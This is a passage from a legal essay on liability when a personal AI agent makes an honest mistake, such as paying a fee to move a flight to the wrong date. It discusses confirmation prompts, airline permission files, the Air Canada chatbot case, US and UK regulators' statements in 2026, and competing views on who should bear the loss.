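| The airline labelled the step as safe | The airline, at least in part | Inference from general rules and one comparable case |

In the first case, responsibility depends largely on what the company published. OpenAI promises in its help pages that users will be asked to confirm payments, which gives a ChatGPT user something to rely on. A company that publishes no list makes no such promise, so it may face less risk than a more open competitor, which would discourage openness.

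In the second case, it matters why approval was off. A user who chose "Skip all approvals" in Claude in Chrome accepted a known risk, whereas Anthropic chose automatic approval for a user who never opened the settings. A court could fairly treat the two differently, although both users' settings would show that no prompt was due. At work, an administrator may have turned approval off, and the employer would normally bear the loss. The EU directive wouldn't help the employer, because it compensates only natural persons.

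In the fourth case, the airline's file marks paying the fee as a step that changes nothing, so the agent doesn't ask the customer first. The airline has then helped to cause the mistake, which is one of the grounds for releasing a customer under the law of mistake. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website's chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and the tribunal rejected this. A false label in a file is also a statement by the airline, although it reaches the customer's software instead of the customer.

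The traveller would still face three difficulties. The label didn't make the agent choose Sunday, so she would have to show that she would have noticed the date if the agent had asked her to confirm. US federal law overrides many state consumer claims about airlines' prices and services, so her best argument would be that the label was a promise the airline broke. She couldn't use the EU product rules, because they don't treat information as a product. The AI company might share the blame, since a careful company wouldn't let a website's label remove a confirmation prompt for a payment.

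### Is ignoring a site's rule evidence of fault?

In the third case, the agent paid without the human approval specified in the airline's file. The file is not a law, and violating it is not automatically negligent. It also doesn't give the traveller a way out of her contract with the airline. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act has a provision for parties that agree on a procedure for detecting errors, but only the party that followed the procedure can use that provision. Here the airline followed the procedure and the traveller's agent did not.

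Against the AI company, the file is more useful as evidence of what the company could have known. California's law otherwise lets the company argue that the harm was unforeseeable, but the company can hardly say that about an unapproved payment if its own logs show that the agent read a rule requiring approval for that very button. The evidence is weaker when the rule has little to do with the harm. For example, the airline's limit of 20 searches an hour protects its servers, so an agent that exceeded it broke a rule unrelated to a wrong date.

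US courts also accept common industry practice as evidence, though not proof, of reasonable care. Hardly any agents read permission files, so a company that ignores one is following common practice. The Personal Agent Protocol could change that practice. If most large agents paused at steps that a site labels "irreversible", a maker whose agent did not pause would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care.

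Under this reasoning, a company whose agent never opens permission files may look less culpable than one whose agent reads them and sometimes fails to comply, because the first company leaves no record of having ignored a file. Courts could avoid rewarding companies for not reading the files by considering what a careful company would have read, as they do with safety warnings. No court seems to have ruled on this question for permission files.

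### Does a confirmation prompt move the blame to the user?

A click on "Approve" usually strengthens the legal case against the traveller because it shows that she authorised the payment, which defeats most disputes with the bank. The comments to the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also recommend that sellers use a confirmation screen to prevent customers from cancelling over their own errors. But that screen shows all the information the customer originally approved, so that she can compare it with what she wanted.

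Many agent prompts don't meet that standard. "Pay the $45 change fee?" is accurate, but it leaves out the new flight date, which would have revealed the mistake. A user who approves it has had no chance to check the date, so it would be wrong to call her careless. If she instead approves "Pay a non-refundable $45 to move your flight from Friday 4 to Sunday 6?", the mistake is at least partly hers.

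A company that knows people seldom refuse a prompt, as Anthropic does from its own experiment, can foresee that some users will approve a mistake. It should not treat their approval as a full defence, even when the prompt was complete. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a user in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for an automated system they barely control.

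Where comparative fault applies, courts can take this into account because they can divide responsibility according to what each party could have done. The EU directive allows courts to reduce the company's liability if the injured person was negligent, and a product's presentation and instructions count in deciding whether it was defective. A vague prompt could therefore count against the company. However, neither route is likely to be available for the $45 fee. Under payment law, the bank treats a transfer as either authorised or unauthorised, with nothing in between, however little the prompt told her.

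### What regulators said in 2026

US and UK regulators have mostly insisted that existing law covers agents. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan reports that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, said on 25 September that this was not the time for new laws. Ferguson objected to language that treats agents as people, because companies could use it to escape liability for what they had caused, and said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that businesses will need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and which limits applied. That is a sensible forecast of what investigators will ask for, but it is not yet a rule. Such logs would also settle most of the traveller's disputes, and the AI company usually holds them.

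The UK's Competition and Markets Authority published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* in March 2026. Its central message to businesses is that "if an AI agent you use does something illegal, you are responsible". The guidance covers agents that a business uses to serve its customers, for example to handle refunds. If the airline's own agent misled the traveller, the airline would be responsible. The guidance doesn't determine who pays when the traveller's agent makes an honest mistake on the airline's site, since picking Sunday isn't illegal.

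On 30 October the CMA, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the data protection regulator and the communications regulator Ofcom issued a joint statement through their common forum, the DRCF. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) sets out how existing law applies to personal AI agents. On 16 November the regulators wrote to ministers about what they expect of the companies that sell these agents.

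The FCA then published its own page for companies, *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). Albu (2026) reports in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange loans or make investment decisions. Companies must work out which of these activities need the FCA's authorisation, and a product that didn't need it at launch may need it later. Authorisation could matter more to the traveller than any general statement about responsibility, because an authorised company has duties to its customers that a software supplier may not have.

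The industry is less confident that existing law is enough. UK Finance (2025), the banks' trade body, told the DRCF that it was unclear how existing principles applied to agents, particularly on liability. In June 2026 PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described the question as "wide open". Existing law does provide an answer for the wrong flight, but under rules whose drafters assumed that a customer either made a payment herself or let another person make it.

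### Three views of who should pay

One view is that the agent is the user's tool. This gives the airline certainty, because it can rely on an order without investigating how the customer's software came to place it. The view also matches the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act and the Ninth Circuit's approach to access. But calling the agent a tool doesn't settle whose tool it is. Under the Act, it belongs to the person who places the order. Ferguson used the same word to stop companies from avoiding responsibility by blaming their agents. When a traveller tells Muse to "move my flight" and goes to bed, the traveller is using Muse, but Meta is also using it in another sense.

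Under this view, the traveller loses a remedy she would have against a human travel agent. If a travel agent booked Sunday against her instructions, she might have to honour the booking, but she could recover her loss from the agent. She can't sue software, and the company behind it has disclaimed most responsibility in its terms. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in 2011 that courts should apply the law of agency to such programs, which would let a user escape some deals that went beyond the authority she had given. *The Future of Agentic AI*, published by the UK regulators' forum, the DRCF, also describes a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on a user's behalf. The law firm Ashurst notes that the paper distinguishes five levels of autonomy, of which "tool" is the lowest.

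A second view, which Guido Calabresi developed in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), puts the loss on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. This is usually the AI company, because its software has access to both the request for Saturday and the click on Sunday. The company can also spread the cost. If one flight change in a hundred went wrong and each mistake cost $45, the company could cover the mistakes for 45 cents per change.

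The main objection is that companies would respond by doing less. They might add prompts to every step, or refuse payments altogether, as Anthropic does. Users might also become careless, or give vague instructions and claim a refund when they disliked the result. US payment law offers a model for limiting this. Banks bear most of the cost of fraud, but customers can be liable for up to $50. A similar rule for agents would give the company a reason to prevent expensive mistakes and the user a reason to state the date clearly. The traveller would pay the $45 fee, but not for a $4,000 ticket to the wrong city.

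The third view divides responsibility among everyone who had some control. An expert group convened by IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, observed that agents can spread accountability and that liability must be divided among more parties than before. In the flight change, for example, the model picked the wrong day, the company set the default, the traveller may have changed it, and the airline wrote the label.

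Shared responsibility is the fairest of the three in principle, but it is the hardest to use for a small claim. To recover $45, the traveller would have to prove how much each party contributed, using logs that she doesn't have. The EU directive solves this problem for the losses it covers by making each liable party responsible for the full amount, so an injured person can claim from any of them and leave them to divide the cost. An equivalent rule for financial losses would let her claim from the AI company, which could then recover the airline's share if a misleading label helped cause the loss.
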